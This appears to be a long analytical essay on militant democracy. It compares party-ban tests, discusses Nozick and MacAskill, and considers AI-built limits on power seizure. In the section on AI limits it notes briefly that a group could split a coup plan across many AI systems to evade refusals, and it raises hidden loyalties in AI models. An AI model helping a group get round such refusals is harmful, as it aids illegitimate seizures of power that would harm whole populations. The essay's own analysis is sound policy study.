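Unlike the NPD, the Alternative for Germany (AfD) has a realistic chance of winning power. Nichau (2026), in *unerwartet*, describes its victory in the Saxony-Anhalt state election on 6 September 2026. Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026) reported on 2 December that the party's candidate there, Ulrich Siegmund, could become the first AfD politician to head a state government, and that several Social Democratic interior ministers wanted to examine banning the party.

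The dispute over banning the AfD is now about the party's aim. Nichau mentions a legal opinion of June 2026 that found the party unconstitutional, and in August at least 1,051 jurists called for proceedings to begin at once, according to n-tv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026). By early December, neither the government nor either chamber of parliament had applied for a ban. Märkische Oderzeitung's *„Sie werden es probieren“* (2026) reports that Alice Weidel, one of the party's leaders, expects an application in 2027. In a separate case, the domestic intelligence agency has given an administrative court its written reasons for classifying the party as "confirmed" right-wing extremist (*Verfassungsschutz begründet AfD-Einstufung vor Gericht* (2026)). Neither that classification nor a court's approval of it would ban the party.

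Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot* cites a May 2026 poll in which 47% of respondents opposed banning the AfD and 38% supported it. A constitutional court is not bound by opinion polls, but a ban on a party with millions of voters would be much harder to enforce than the bans of the 1950s, and many more citizens would lose the representatives they had chosen. The potentiality requirement protects parties while they are small, but by the time a party meets it, banning that party may have become politically very damaging.

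### The European Court and the Welfare Party

Turkey's Islamist Welfare Party (Refah Partisi) came first in the 1995 general election with about a fifth of the vote, and its leader became prime minister in a coalition the following year. The Constitutional Court dissolved the party in 1998, and the European Court of Human Rights unanimously upheld the decision in *Refah Partisi v. Turkey* (2003).

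The European judges asked whether there was plausible evidence of a "sufficiently imminent" risk to democracy, whether the leaders' words and actions could fairly count as the party's own, and whether these gave a clear picture of a society incompatible with democracy. They concluded that the party wanted separate legal systems for different religious communities and the introduction of Islamic law, and that some of its leaders had left open the use of force. Its election results and time in office showed that it had a real chance of carrying out its plans. The court added that a state need not wait to act until a party has seized power and begun to put such plans into practice.

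The German court maintains that its 2017 test fully meets the European requirements. The two are in some tension, because the German judges require no specific danger and the European judges ask for imminence. The difference is smaller than it seems, since "imminent" in *Refah* meant roughly that the party might soon govern alone, not that riots were about to break out.

The ban did not keep all of the party's politicians out of power. Turkey's court dissolved the party's successor in 2001, and a group of former members then founded the Justice and Development Party. It won the 2002 election with a more moderate programme and governed for more than two decades under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who had been the Welfare Party's mayor of Istanbul. The bans may have persuaded these politicians to change what they campaigned for.

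### The American tests

American courts have mostly dealt with speech, because the United States, unlike Germany, has no procedure for banning parties. In *Schenck v. United States* (1919), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a Socialist Party official whose leaflets urged drafted men to oppose conscription during the First World War. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes asked whether the words created a "clear and present danger" of an evil that Congress had a right to prevent. This test was looser than its wording suggests, because the government did not have to show that the leaflets had persuaded anyone to resist the draft.

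In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), eleven leaders of the American Communist Party appealed their convictions for conspiring to organise a party that would teach and advocate revolution, which was a crime under the Smith Act of 1940. They were not charged with attempting a revolution. In the appeal court, Judge Learned Hand asked whether the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability", justified the restriction on speech needed to avoid it. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions. Chief Justice Vinson adopted Hand's formula in the leading opinion and wrote that the government need not wait until "the putsch is about to be executed". Justice Douglas dissented, calling American Communists "miserable merchants of unwanted ideas" and objecting that the court had no evidence of their strength.

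In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court made it much harder for the government to punish people for advocating force. Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, had told a filmed rally that there might have to be some revenge if the government went on suppressing white people. The court overturned his conviction, holding that a state may punish advocacy of force only if the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), it added that advocating illegal action "at some indefinite future time" is protected.

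This table compares the main tests and applies them to the example community. The German and European tests are applied as if the community had founded a political party.

| Test | Aim | Capacity or probability | Imminence | Gravity | Example community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPD ruling (1956) | Hostile and actively pursued | Not needed | Not needed | Threat to the constitutional core | Ban likely if it works towards its aim |
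| NPD ruling (2017) | Same | Success at least possible | Not needed | Same | Depends on its AI systems |
| Funding ruling (2024) | Same | Not needed | Not needed | Same | Loses public money if it works towards its aim |
| *Refah* (2003) | Incompatible with democracy | Real chance of power | Needed, loosely | Threat to democracy | Probably too early for a ban |
| *Schenck* (1919) | Intended effect of the words | Clear danger | Present danger | Any evil Congress may prevent | Probably protected for now |
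| *Dennis* (1951) | Intent to overthrow by force | Weighed against gravity | Not needed | Weighed against probability | Restricted if the stakes are permanent |
| *Brandenburg* (1969) | Intent to incite | Likely to succeed | Needed | Not weighed | Sermons protected |

Under the 2017 test, the community's sermons would be enough to establish its aim. It is only 1% of the population, so it would probably escape a ban if votes were its only route to power. But the judges also considered whether the NPD could succeed outside parliament, so engineers' testimony about the community's machines might decide the case. Under *Brandenburg*, a promise to abolish other creeds "as soon as we are able" is close to the speech protected in *Hess*, which advocated illegal action at some indefinite future time. *Brandenburg* protects the preaching but leaves open whether the government may regulate the machines.

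A religious community that never founded a party would have less protection in Germany than a party would. The interior minister can ban an association directed against the constitutional order, and the association then has to challenge the ban in court. In December 2001 the minister banned the Caliphate State, a Cologne group of about 1,100 people who wanted to replace democracy with Islamic rule, days after parliament removed an exemption for religious associations. The courts upheld the ban. The Caliphate State was less peaceful than the example community. A court had already convicted its leader of publicly calling for a rival's murder.

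### What permanent stakes do to the *Dennis* formula

Hand's formula allows a restriction when

*P* × *L* > *R*

where *P* is the probability of the harm, *L* is its size and *R* is the cost of the restriction. The government may therefore act whenever *P* exceeds *R*/*L*. If the harm is ten times as bad as the restriction, the threshold is one in ten. If it is a million times as bad, odds of one in a million are enough.

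This threshold still excludes many cases when the harm is one that courts usually consider, such as a riot or even a failed coup. It would exclude almost none when the harm is lock-in. A creed that nobody could ever dislodge might affect all future generations, and almost any estimate of that loss would be far more than a million times the harm of closing one community's temples. The government could then restrict any group whose chance of taking over was not practically zero, including a small prayer group that rents a server. Rawls rejected the formula for a similar reason when he proposed his constitutional-crisis rule.

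Richard Posner, an American judge who applied economics to law, had already added two terms to the formula in a 1986 article on free speech. In his version, a restriction is justified when

*V* + *E* < *P* × *L*/(1 + *i*)^*n*

*V* is the value of the speech that would be lost and *E* is the harm done by legal errors. The last part discounts a harm *n* years away at a yearly rate of *i*. This makes imminence matter again, but only weakly. At 3% a year, a loss a century away counts for about a nineteenth of its size. A loss a million times worse than the restriction would still count as about 52,000 times worse, so a one in 52,000 chance of it would justify acting.

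In *Catastrophe* (2004), Posner applied cost-benefit analysis to asteroids, bioterrorism and other disasters that people tend to ignore because they are unlikely. He estimated the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, a deliberately low figure. Removing an annual risk of one in ten million would then be worth $60 million a year. He thought the same reasoning could justify giving up some civil liberties to reduce the risk of catastrophic terrorism. When nobody could estimate a probability, he suggested looking for precautions that would be clearly worthwhile across a range of plausible figures.

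This approach suits asteroids better than it suits intolerant communities. Tracking an asteroid does not wrong anyone or make a collision more likely. A power to suppress movements can itself lead to a permanent tyranny, and a version of the formula that ignores this counts the largest stake on one side only. Suppose the power reduces the chance of a takeover by *a* but adds a chance *b* that some future government will use it to make its own rule permanent. If both outcomes are equally bad, the restriction is worthwhile only when

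(*a* − *b*) × *L* > *R*

If *b* is greater than *a*, a larger *L* strengthens the case against the restriction. For example, a law is not worth passing if it removes a one-in-a-million chance of a takeover but adds a one-in-100,000 chance that a later president will abuse it. The cases of Päts and Dollfuss show that *b* is not negligible.

*Brandenburg* avoids the problem because it does not consider how grave the threatened harm is, so no prediction of disaster can justify punishing a speaker whose listeners are not about to act. But judges applying it may act too late in the fast case of the timing model, especially against a group that relies on machines and never needs to incite anyone. The 2017 German test avoids both problems better than the others because it requires real evidence of capacity, however grave the threat, and still lets the court act before a specific danger exists. It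 would need much faster procedures to work against a group whose power depended on its machines.

### How often an accurate test would be wrong

Each of these tests requires predicting what a group will do, and most groups that look alarming never try to seize power. Suppose a country has 100,000 groups with intolerant creeds, 100 of which would end democracy if they could. Suppose also that officials have a test that correctly identifies 95% of the dangerous groups and 95% of the harmless ones.

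The test flags 95 of the 100 dangerous groups and misses five. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 harmless groups, or 4,995. About 98% of the 5,090 flagged groups are therefore harmless. The officials could truthfully tell a court that their method is 95% accurate, but a judge would be badly mistaken to conclude that a flagged group was 95% likely to be dangerous.

Testing the flagged groups again would help if the second test made its mistakes independently of the first. About 90 dangerous groups and 250 harmless ones would remain flagged, so 73% of the flagged groups would still be harmless. A third such test would reduce that share to about 13%, but the officials would have missed 14 dangerous groups across the three tests. This supports requiring separate evidence of aim, action and capacity, as the German court did in 2017. In practice the mistakes would not be independent, because an official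 who already believes that a group means harm is likely to see its purchase of computers as preparation.

When the stakes are extreme, the *Dennis* formula makes even a good test pointless. Of the 94,910 groups that pass the test, five are dangerous, or about 1 in 19,000. If a takeover would be a million times worse than a restriction, the formula would justify restricting any group with more than a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous. The government would therefore be entitled to restrict the groups that passed as well as those that failed.

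### How exceptions have spread

Prosecutors first used the Smith Act's advocacy provisions in 1941 against members of the Socialist Workers Party, a small Trotskyist group in Minneapolis. The Communist Party, which regarded Trotskyists as traitors, supported the prosecution. In 1949 the party's own leaders were tried under the same law, and the judge jailed their lawyers for contempt. After *Dennis* the government indicted more than a hundred other party officials, many of them local organisers. These prosecutions mostly stopped after *Yates v. United States* (1957), in which the Supreme Court distinguished teaching a doctrine from urging people to act on it.

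In Germany, the 1956 ban on the Communist Party, which had the support of about one voter in fifty, led to criminal cases against people who continued Communist activity. The World Socialist Web Site (2017), which opposed the ban on political grounds, reports that courts imposed long prison sentences, that members lost property and jobs, and that many had earlier suffered for resisting the Nazis. The legal scholar Alexander von Brünneck estimated that prosecutors investigated about 125,000 people in such political cases between 1951 and 1968, and that courts convicted some 6,000 to 7,000.

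Militant democracy has also influenced measures against whole populations, not only parties. e-flux Conversations' *Trump and the History of "Militant Democracy" in the US* summarises work by the historian Udi Greenberg, who finds this influence in the American government's wartime policy of preventive detention. The government held Japanese Americans and thousands of people from Latin America in camps. It selected them largely by ancestry, and most had done nothing wrong.

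German writers worried about some of these effects before the country had modern political parties. Erbentraut finds that in the 1830s and 1840s critics already argued that bans were useless, dangerous and contrary to the freedom they were meant to protect. The philosopher Karl Rosenkranz warned in 1843 that a suppressed party would become a fanatical secret society. Carl Theodor Welcker, a liberal jurist, proposed punishing individual members for specific acts instead of banning the whole organisation. He would have allowed temporary emergency restrictions under parliament's control.

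The United States and West Germany later narrowed their exceptions. The Supreme Court retreated from *Dennis* within six years, and West Germany allowed a new communist party in 1968. Judges and voters who were still free to change course made these corrections, but too late for people who had already spent years in prison.

### Whether the choice of whom to exclude is arbitrary

*What's Wrong with Militant Democracy?* (Invernizzi Accetti and Zuckerman, 2017) argues that better tests would not solve the basic problem. The members of a democracy are supposed to make its rules together, but they cannot decide democratically who counts as a member, because they would first have to know who is entitled to vote on it. Under a law against "enemies of democracy", some official has to decide who those enemies are, and no rule can fully determine the choice. The paper concludes that the decision is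 always partly arbitrary, and that people in power can use it to exclude more and more of their opponents.

As one reply, Alexander Kirshner's *A Theory of Militant Democracy* (2014) argues that opponents of democracy keep their own claim to take part in politics. The state may restrict them only as far as necessary to stop them from depriving others of the same claim, and it should treat the restriction as a real loss to them even when it is justified. A court following this approach has to decide whether someone is interfering with other people's participation, as courts already do in voter intimidation trials. It does not have to decide who belongs to the people. Judges still have discretion, as they do in most areas of law. The weakness of this reply is that it gives clear guidance mainly about groups that have begun to interfere, and the example community has not.

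Bastiaan Rijpkema, a Dutch legal philosopher, tries to make the choice less arbitrary by narrowing the aims that can justify a restriction. In *Militant Democracy* (2018), he develops an idea from a 1936 lecture by the jurist George van den Bergh. Unlike other systems, democracy can correct its own mistakes. If a majority passes foolish or even cruel laws, a later majority can repeal them. A democracy may rule out in advance only the decision to give up this ability, since nobody could reverse it afterwards. A party that wants higher taxes, a state church or a king may therefore compete freely, as long as voters could later reverse the policy.

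This criterion fits the danger of lock-in better than any of the courts' tests because it focuses on irreversible decisions. The community's plan to abolish all other creeds clearly meets it, since no dissenters would be left free to undo the decision. A secular company's plan to make its own control of a country permanent would also meet it. Rijpkema's principle identifies which aims a democracy may resist, but it doesn't settle what evidence is needed or when to act. It also gives the community some protection, because a ban that future voters could not lift would itself be irreversible.

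## Arrangements that confine intolerant communities, and who would enforce them

A court that restricts a movement has to predict what the movement will do. That prediction would matter less if a society could let the example community keep its creed, and perhaps govern itself, while leaving it no means of imposing anything on its neighbours. Political philosophers and researchers on advanced AI have proposed several arrangements for doing this, all of which depend on somebody strong enough to keep the community within its limits.

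### Separate communities with a right to leave

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that no single society could be ideal for everyone. He asked readers to imagine designing a world to live in, where everyone they put there could leave for a world of their own design. Such a world would last only if none of its members could think of a better one to join. Nobody could exploit anyone else for long, because the victims would leave.

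Nozick thought the nearest real equivalent was a framework in which people form whatever communities they like and compete for members. The framework is libertarian, but a community within it could hold all its property in common, ban alcohol, or require everyone to pray.

Nozick classified utopians by what they want for other people. "Existential" utopians want their kind of community to exist somewhere, "missionary" utopians hope to persuade everyone to join it, and "imperialistic" utopians would force everyone to join. Nozick's framework suits the first two groups, but the imperialists will oppose it as long as anybody disagrees with them, and Nozick accepted that it could not satisfy everybody.

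The example community is imperialistic in this sense. Under Nozick's framework it could have its own land, laws and missionaries, and would have to give up only its plan to abolish other creeds. But that plan is what its members care about, so they would probably accept the framework only while they were too weak to overturn it.

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas would leave communities even more to themselves. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he pictures a free society as a group of islands in a sea of mutual toleration, with no central authority responsible for making the islands just. He considers people free if they may leave an association whose authority they reject, even if it denies them freedom and equality while they stay. Kukathas accepts that some communities will treat their members, including children, badly. He thinks a state strong enough to correct them all would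 be more dangerous, since its moral mistakes would affect everyone.

His critics reply that many people cannot really leave. The philosopher Leslie Green had warned in the 1990s that a society that ignores minorities within its minority groups could become "a mosaic of tyrannies". People who leave can also lose everything they have. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that men whom a Hutterite colony had expelled for joining another church had no claim to a share of its property, because the colony's members owned nothing individually. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued that girls often have the least chance of leaving the groups that treat them worst, since those groups tend to give them little education and marry them off young.

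Children are the hardest case, because they never chose the community. Nozick said somebody must make sure they know about the alternatives, but he admitted that their parents might think it vital that they not know, and he did not resolve the conflict. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school at about 14. Justice Douglas objected that the court should have found out what the children wanted.

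A right to leave is of little use to a child in the example community unless she has learned to read books from outside, knows that other people would take her in, and can speak privately to someone who isn't a member. The community would see these safeguards as an attempt to convert its children, and it would be partly right. The safeguards still seem justified, because the adults' freedom to live by their creed does not entitle them to make sure that nobody born among them can ever reject it.

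Advanced AI could make the right to leave meaningless without abolishing it. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* (Ramsahoye, 2026) describes AI systems that screen every message entering a community. In an extreme case, rulers might design their people's minds so that nobody wanted to leave. If inspectors then found that residents were allowed to leave but never did, that would not show whether the residents were free.

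Ramsahoye compares possible futures by how well communities preserve their cultures and how easily people and ideas cross their borders. Nozick's framework needs a good deal of both. If borders are open but cultures are weak, one aggressive culture may absorb all the others, and communities that seal themselves off in response may trap their members permanently. Borders that let dissenters leave will usually also let missionaries in, including very persuasive AI systems. *How to make the future better* suggests developing communication tools that governments would struggle to censor, even with advanced AI. The proposal is aimed at existing autocracies, but such tools could also help people in a closed community learn what life is like elsewhere.

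### Giving everyone a share of the universe

Dividing up resources would separate people more thoroughly. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill* (2018), MacAskill suggested giving about ten billion people equal shares of the universe, perhaps a thousand galaxies each, and letting them trade. He thought this would lead to "a pretty good outcome". In another interview, *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he imagined a compromise in which different parts of civilisation pursue different values.

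The example community's half a million members would receive 500 million galaxies and could fill them all with temples. This is only 0.005% of the total, so their neighbours would lose very little. Neither side would have to persuade or outvote the other, and the community's intolerance would not harm people it could not reach.

MacAskill wondered from the start whether anyone could enforce the division, though he knew of some arguments that it was possible. He also worried that if one moral view is correct, many people might miss it and waste their shares.

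In later work he identified more problems with compromise, but he still called it the most promising route to a near-best future in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, published in April 2026. He said his biggest worry about relying on widely spread power and trade was extortion. For example, someone might threaten to open the worst possible factory farm unless others paid to prevent it.

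Sovereign shares would make this kind of extortion easier, because nobody would have the right to enter another person's galaxies to stop what was happening there. Forethought points out that carrying out even a few threats could destroy much of the value of the future, because some terrible things may take far fewer resources to create than anything good enough to make up for them. Suppose people use 99% of all resources well and 1% to carry out threats, and that each unit of resources spent on threats does 50 times as much harm as a unit used well does good. The harm would then cancel about half of the good.

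Fanatics might be particularly good at extortion and bad at trade. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that people believe fanatics' threats more readily than their promises. If someone thinks you are evil and deserve to suffer, you will probably believe their threats to hurt you, but you may doubt their offers to help.

The plan also covers only people alive at the time of the division. Anyone born later in a believer's thousand galaxies would live under an absolute ruler, and the nearest border might be millions of light years away. Equal shares for the first generation could therefore leave nearly everyone who ever lives with no share. To protect them, the founders would have to limit what owners could do to their subjects, and somebody would have to enforce those limits across enormous distances.

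Conditions would be much easier to impose before anyone left the solar system. Forethought suggests that if one powerholder seemed likely to do something catastrophic, the others could refuse to let him leave until he had made commitments they could verify. But if those commitments failed later, the others might be too far away to respond.

On Earth, people already live on the land. When Britain partitioned India in 1947, partly to separate Hindus and Muslims politically, more than ten million people fled across the new borders and hundreds of thousands died. The example community's members live among their neighbours, so giving them a territory would mean moving many people or leaving some neighbours under the creed's rule.

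### Shared decisions that need more than a majority

Some decisions, such as whether to release a dangerous technology, affect everyone and cannot be divided into shares. Majority rule on these decisions gives a small creed little protection. Forethought warns that a majority might ban things it doesn't care about much but that a minority values highly. Requiring a supermajority, such as three-quarters of voters, makes such bans harder to pass.

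The same three-quarters rule can give a small group a lot of leverage. If 74.5% of voters support a proposal and 24.5% oppose it, the example community's 1% decides the result and can ask for something in return. This will happen only occasionally, but if decisions had to be unanimous, the community could block every one.

Giving each member of parliament a veto badly weakened the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth. From 1652 a single member could end a session and cancel everything passed in it. Foreign powers found they could paralyse the country by bribing one deputy. Reformers abolished the veto in 1791, but the Commonwealth's neighbours had already taken some of its territory, and they divided the rest within four years.

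The less a group minds if negotiations fail, the more leverage it has. Suppose an agreement would be worth 99 to the rest of the country and 1 to the community. If the community has a veto, it loses only 1 by refusing, so it can demand nearly all of the 99. Fanatics who regard compromise as betrayal might refuse even that.

Requiring a supermajority works best for irreversible decisions, as long as the world stays open to change if the vote fails. MacAskill calls an arrangement designed to keep options open a "lock-out". His example in the 80,000 Hours interview is a ban on settling other star systems before 2100, because people who left later might never catch up with those who went first. With a rule like this, the most a stubborn minority can do is delay an irreversible step.

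Delay also does harm, so a minority could still demand concessions in return for its consent. If the proposal would save lives, some people will die while the others bargain. A country that wants to protect itself should also make it hard to entrench a creed and easy to remove one, so a simple majority should be able to repeal ordinary laws. If repeal needed a three-quarters majority, an intolerant movement that won power once could keep its laws with the support of just over a quarter of voters.

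### A few prohibitions for everyone

A constitution for a diverse world could leave nearly everything to individual communities and forbid a few things everywhere. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* proposes a ban on inflicting extreme involuntary suffering, which people can support for very different religious or secular reasons. The ban would directly prevent the worst outcome the essay discusses, in which fanatics use advanced AI to build a real hell for their enemies.

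The example community could accept this rule and still carry out its plan, because it could abolish other creeds without making anyone suffer extremely. It could close their schools, take over their temples and use very persuasive AI to convert their children. Within a few generations, only one creed would be left. To prevent this, the constitution would also have to forbid taking away other people's freedom to live by different values, which the community can't sincerely agree to.

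Even the narrower ban would be hard to apply. If a believer who grew up hearing that she deserved to suffer chose a painful lifelong penance, officials would have to judge how free that choice was. People who think that animals or digital minds can suffer would interpret the ban much more broadly than others. If conscious minds could run on ordinary computers, someone could also break the ban in private, with no visible victim. To catch every violation, officials would need the power to search every computer, and that power would be very useful to a tyrant.

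The essay proposes protecting fanatics' deepest concerns as well as everyone else's. One good reason is that people with something to lose have a stronger incentive to keep the peace. In an interview published as *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), MacAskill similarly suggests that people in rich democracies rarely rebel partly because their lives are already quite good and a rebellion would put that at risk.

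In the earlier illustration of Lewis's treaty of toleration, coexistence was worth 60 and victory 100, so a group had reason to fight if its chance of winning was above 60%. If guarantees for its holy places and worship raised the value of coexistence to 80, that threshold would rise to 80%. This would make peace more stable, but would not restrain a group that was nearly certain to win.

There is also a moral reason. The essay notes that many fanatics can reform and warns against treating them as irredeemably evil. A constitution that promised never to force them to renounce their faith or alter their minds would give them the same protection it asked them to give others.

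But some of their concerns are about what other people do, and nobody can promise a believer that false worship will stop everywhere. Other concerns conflict directly. The Al-Aqsa Mosque, the third holiest site in Islam, stands on the Temple Mount, the holiest site in Judaism, and both sides claim sovereignty over the site. Leaders who agree to compromise may also be in danger from their own side. The essay mentions that fundamentalists have assassinated such leaders among both Jews and Muslims. One such fundamentalist killed the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995.

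### Limits built into AI systems

Developers can train AI systems to help people of any creed with ordinary tasks but refuse to help anyone seize power.

The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 says that Claude should never help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate power. It explains that such seizures have traditionally needed many people to cooperate, and that replacing those people with AI could remove an important check. Within that limit, Anthropic wants Claude to be an AI that people of many religions and worldviews would welcome. The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rule out using the company's models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to undermine people's participation in civic life. They also tell the models to present contested questions fairly and not to pursue an agenda of their own.

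Under these rules, the example community could use the systems to run its hospitals, translate its scriptures and probably write many of its sermons, but the systems should refuse to help it plan a coup. The rules fit the distinction between belief and capacity better than a ban on the creed would, because members lose only the help they would need to force the creed on others.

It is hard to decide which ways of gaining power are illegitimate. Under Anthropic's constitution, legitimacy depends on whether the process is fair, whether the resulting power remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether people are acting openly. The community is open about its plan, but it would leave nobody able to check its power afterwards, so an AI system should refuse to help. A government that wanted to close the community's temples might also fail the test if it ignored the courts.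 The case would be harder to judge if the community won an election and then weakened the courts through a series of small legal changes. Members could also divide the work among many AI systems so that no single system was given the whole plan.

The rules cannot bind everyone who uses AI, because the community owns its systems and could train them not to refuse. The rules would therefore most affect users who rent models from a company, including many governments and businesses. They also depend on who writes them. MacAskill says that a few people inside the leading companies currently decide the models' character. He suggests that governments require developers to publish a constitution for their models and provide strong evidence that the models follow it and have no hidden goals. Such evidence would be valuable, but nobody yet knows how to produce it reliably.

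*AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System*, from the American think tank R Street Institute, argues that the biggest danger is imposing one all-purpose morality on every AI system. The institute wants public policy to encourage as many different models as possible. Systems that do specialised and dangerous work would follow the ethical code of the relevant profession. A military system, for example, might follow the code that binds soldiers.

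This is a strong objection to training every model to teach the same moral outlook. It is much weaker against a rule that models must not help anyone seize power, because that rule leaves users free to believe what they like. But a wide variety of models also makes it more likely that at least one developer will leave the rule out, and people planning a coup would choose that developer's model.

MacAskill thinks AI systems should go somewhat further than refusing, and could encourage people to reflect on their values and consider how their actions affect others, without promoting a particular moral view. Wiblin objects that many people would find it disturbing to use a system that tried to improve them by its own standards. The example community's parents would object if a homework assistant encouraged their children to reflect on the creed. But without the assistant, a child with no other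 contact with outsiders might never be encouraged to do so.

### Who would control the enforcer

Nozick's framework needs a central authority to stop communities from invading one another and to protect people's right to leave. He admitted that controlling such an authority was a difficult and important problem, but set it aside because he had nothing new to say about it. Advanced AI makes the problem much worse, because an enforcer strong enough to stop every intolerant group could impose its own creed without anyone being able to prevent it.

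One response is to make sure that whoever holds this power has good values. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives this approach some support. It focuses on people's values more than on political systems, partly because people with dangerous values can change the system they live under. It also warns that an AI system that faithfully obeyed a Stalin would be no improvement.

MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that many people who worry about existential risk favour concentrating power. They fear that if many groups could make devastating bioweapons or uncontrollable AI, one of them eventually would, and that perhaps only a single powerful actor could prevent it. He doesn't think this view is crazy, but he would keep power widely distributed. He thinks any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views even after careful thought, and that the people who reach the top are unusually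 likely to be ruthless.

The case for spreading power seems stronger overall, because it doesn't require anyone to pick the right ruler in advance or trust him not to change. If one of several powers turns out to have terrible values, the others can still resist it. But that would help little if a single group could kill nearly everyone before the others had time to react. It would make sense to put the few weapons capable of this under very tight control and to divide that control among several parties.

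Forethought has explored a version of this idea, in which a coalition of mainly democratic countries would build superintelligent AI together. Some people called the proposal dystopian when it appeared. MacAskill acknowledges a "huge tension" between such a project and his opposition to concentrated power. He prefers it to a project run by the United States alone, because any one democracy might become authoritarian during this period, but even five are unlikely to all do so. Each member country would also want the shared AI systems to refuse to help with a coup in any of the others. He is undecided whether the coalition would be better than leaving development to regulated private companies.

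The protection a coalition offers depends on how many members must agree before it acts. Suppose it has five member countries, each with an independent 20% chance of becoming authoritarian. Suppose also that the authoritarian governments would work together, either to misuse the coalition's power or to block it from stopping a real threat.

| Countries that must agree | Chance that authoritarian members can misuse the power | Chance that they can block its use |
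|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 26% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 6% | 6% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 67% |

With one country in sole charge, the chance of misuse and the chance of failing to act would each be 20%. Requiring three out of five countries to agree reduces each to about 6%. Requiring four would be better if misuse would be permanent and most threats would not be, even though the coalition would fail to act more often.

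The calculation depends heavily on the countries being independent. If all five relied on AI systems from one company, a hidden loyalty in those systems could give one person control of all five countries, and the benefit of having five members would largely disappear. R Street's argument for a variety of models therefore applies to the enforcer as much as to ordinary users.

Several roughly equal powers might also restrain one another without a common enforcer. MacAskill is more hopeful about this than he might once have been, because he no longer expects AI to leap from below human level to superintelligence in a few days. His colleagues' best guess is that when AI takes over AI research, it might produce about five years of progress in one. That may still give other countries and companies time to notice that somebody is getting ahead and respond. *How to make the future better* also suggests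 giving citizens wide access to superintelligent advisers, so they can defend their share of power.

A balance of power protects communities from one another better than it protects people from their own rulers. If each power is too strong for the others to attack, an intolerant government can stop its subjects from leaving, and nobody will be able to help them. An enforcer could guarantee their right to leave only if it were strong enough to overpower that government, and an enforcer that strong could become a global tyrant. A world that is very safe from global tyranny may therefore have to tolerate some local tyrants. This compromise is hard to accept, but people under a local tyrant at least have neighbours who know they are there and may one day find a way to help them leave.

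### Whom viatopia and the long reflection would admit

MacAskill's proposals leave the final choice of values to a later and wiser society. In 2018 he described the long reflection as a period in which perhaps ten billion people would spend 10,000 years debating what is valuable, after reducing the risk of extinction almost to zero. In the Future of Life Institute interview he said it would be reckless to tell an AI system to work out what was right and then do it. In his view, AI systems could offer arguments, but people should make the judgements.

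In January 2026, MacAskill proposed a broader goal, "viatopia", in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* A viatopia is a society that has not yet chosen its destination but is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures. A long reflection would be one kind of viatopia, and Nozick's framework might be another. MacAskill thinks such a society should keep many futures possible, help better arguments win, and be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it. An intolerant community puts these aims in conflict, since its members are part of the society's variety but would end the process of choosing a future if they could.

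MacAskill defines a viatopia more precisely as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A society with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of falling permanently to an intolerant creed would qualify if the creed's victory had zero value, because its expected value would be 60% of the best outcome's. If the victory were as bad as the best outcome is good, the expected value would be 20%, too low to qualify. Whether a society could admit the example community and still be a viatopia therefore depends partly on how bad the community's victory would be.

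He leaves open which people and other beings should have power, and mentions AI systems and future generations as possibilities. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* calls equal representation for all living humans a natural starting point because it is fair and inclusive.

*Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?* considers the possibility that careful reflection would lead people to different conclusions. A superintelligent Taoist and a superintelligent Confucian might each examine the world and decide to stay as they were, because the Taoist values self-expression most and the Confucian values perfection most. If so, excluding people matters more than it would if everyone converged, because those who remain may never reach the conclusions the excluded would have reached. The people who decide whom to admit therefore help decide which values win, and they cannot justify an exclusion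 by saying that the excluded would eventually have changed their minds.

The example community's humans could take part fairly safely as long as they had 1% of the votes and no veto. Others could hear their arguments and learn from them, and the community would have a peaceful way to pursue its aims. But if AI systems could vote and each of the half a million members created 100 AI believers, the community would have 50.5 million votes against its neighbours' 49.5 million. It could then abolish every other creed by majority vote without breaking any rules.
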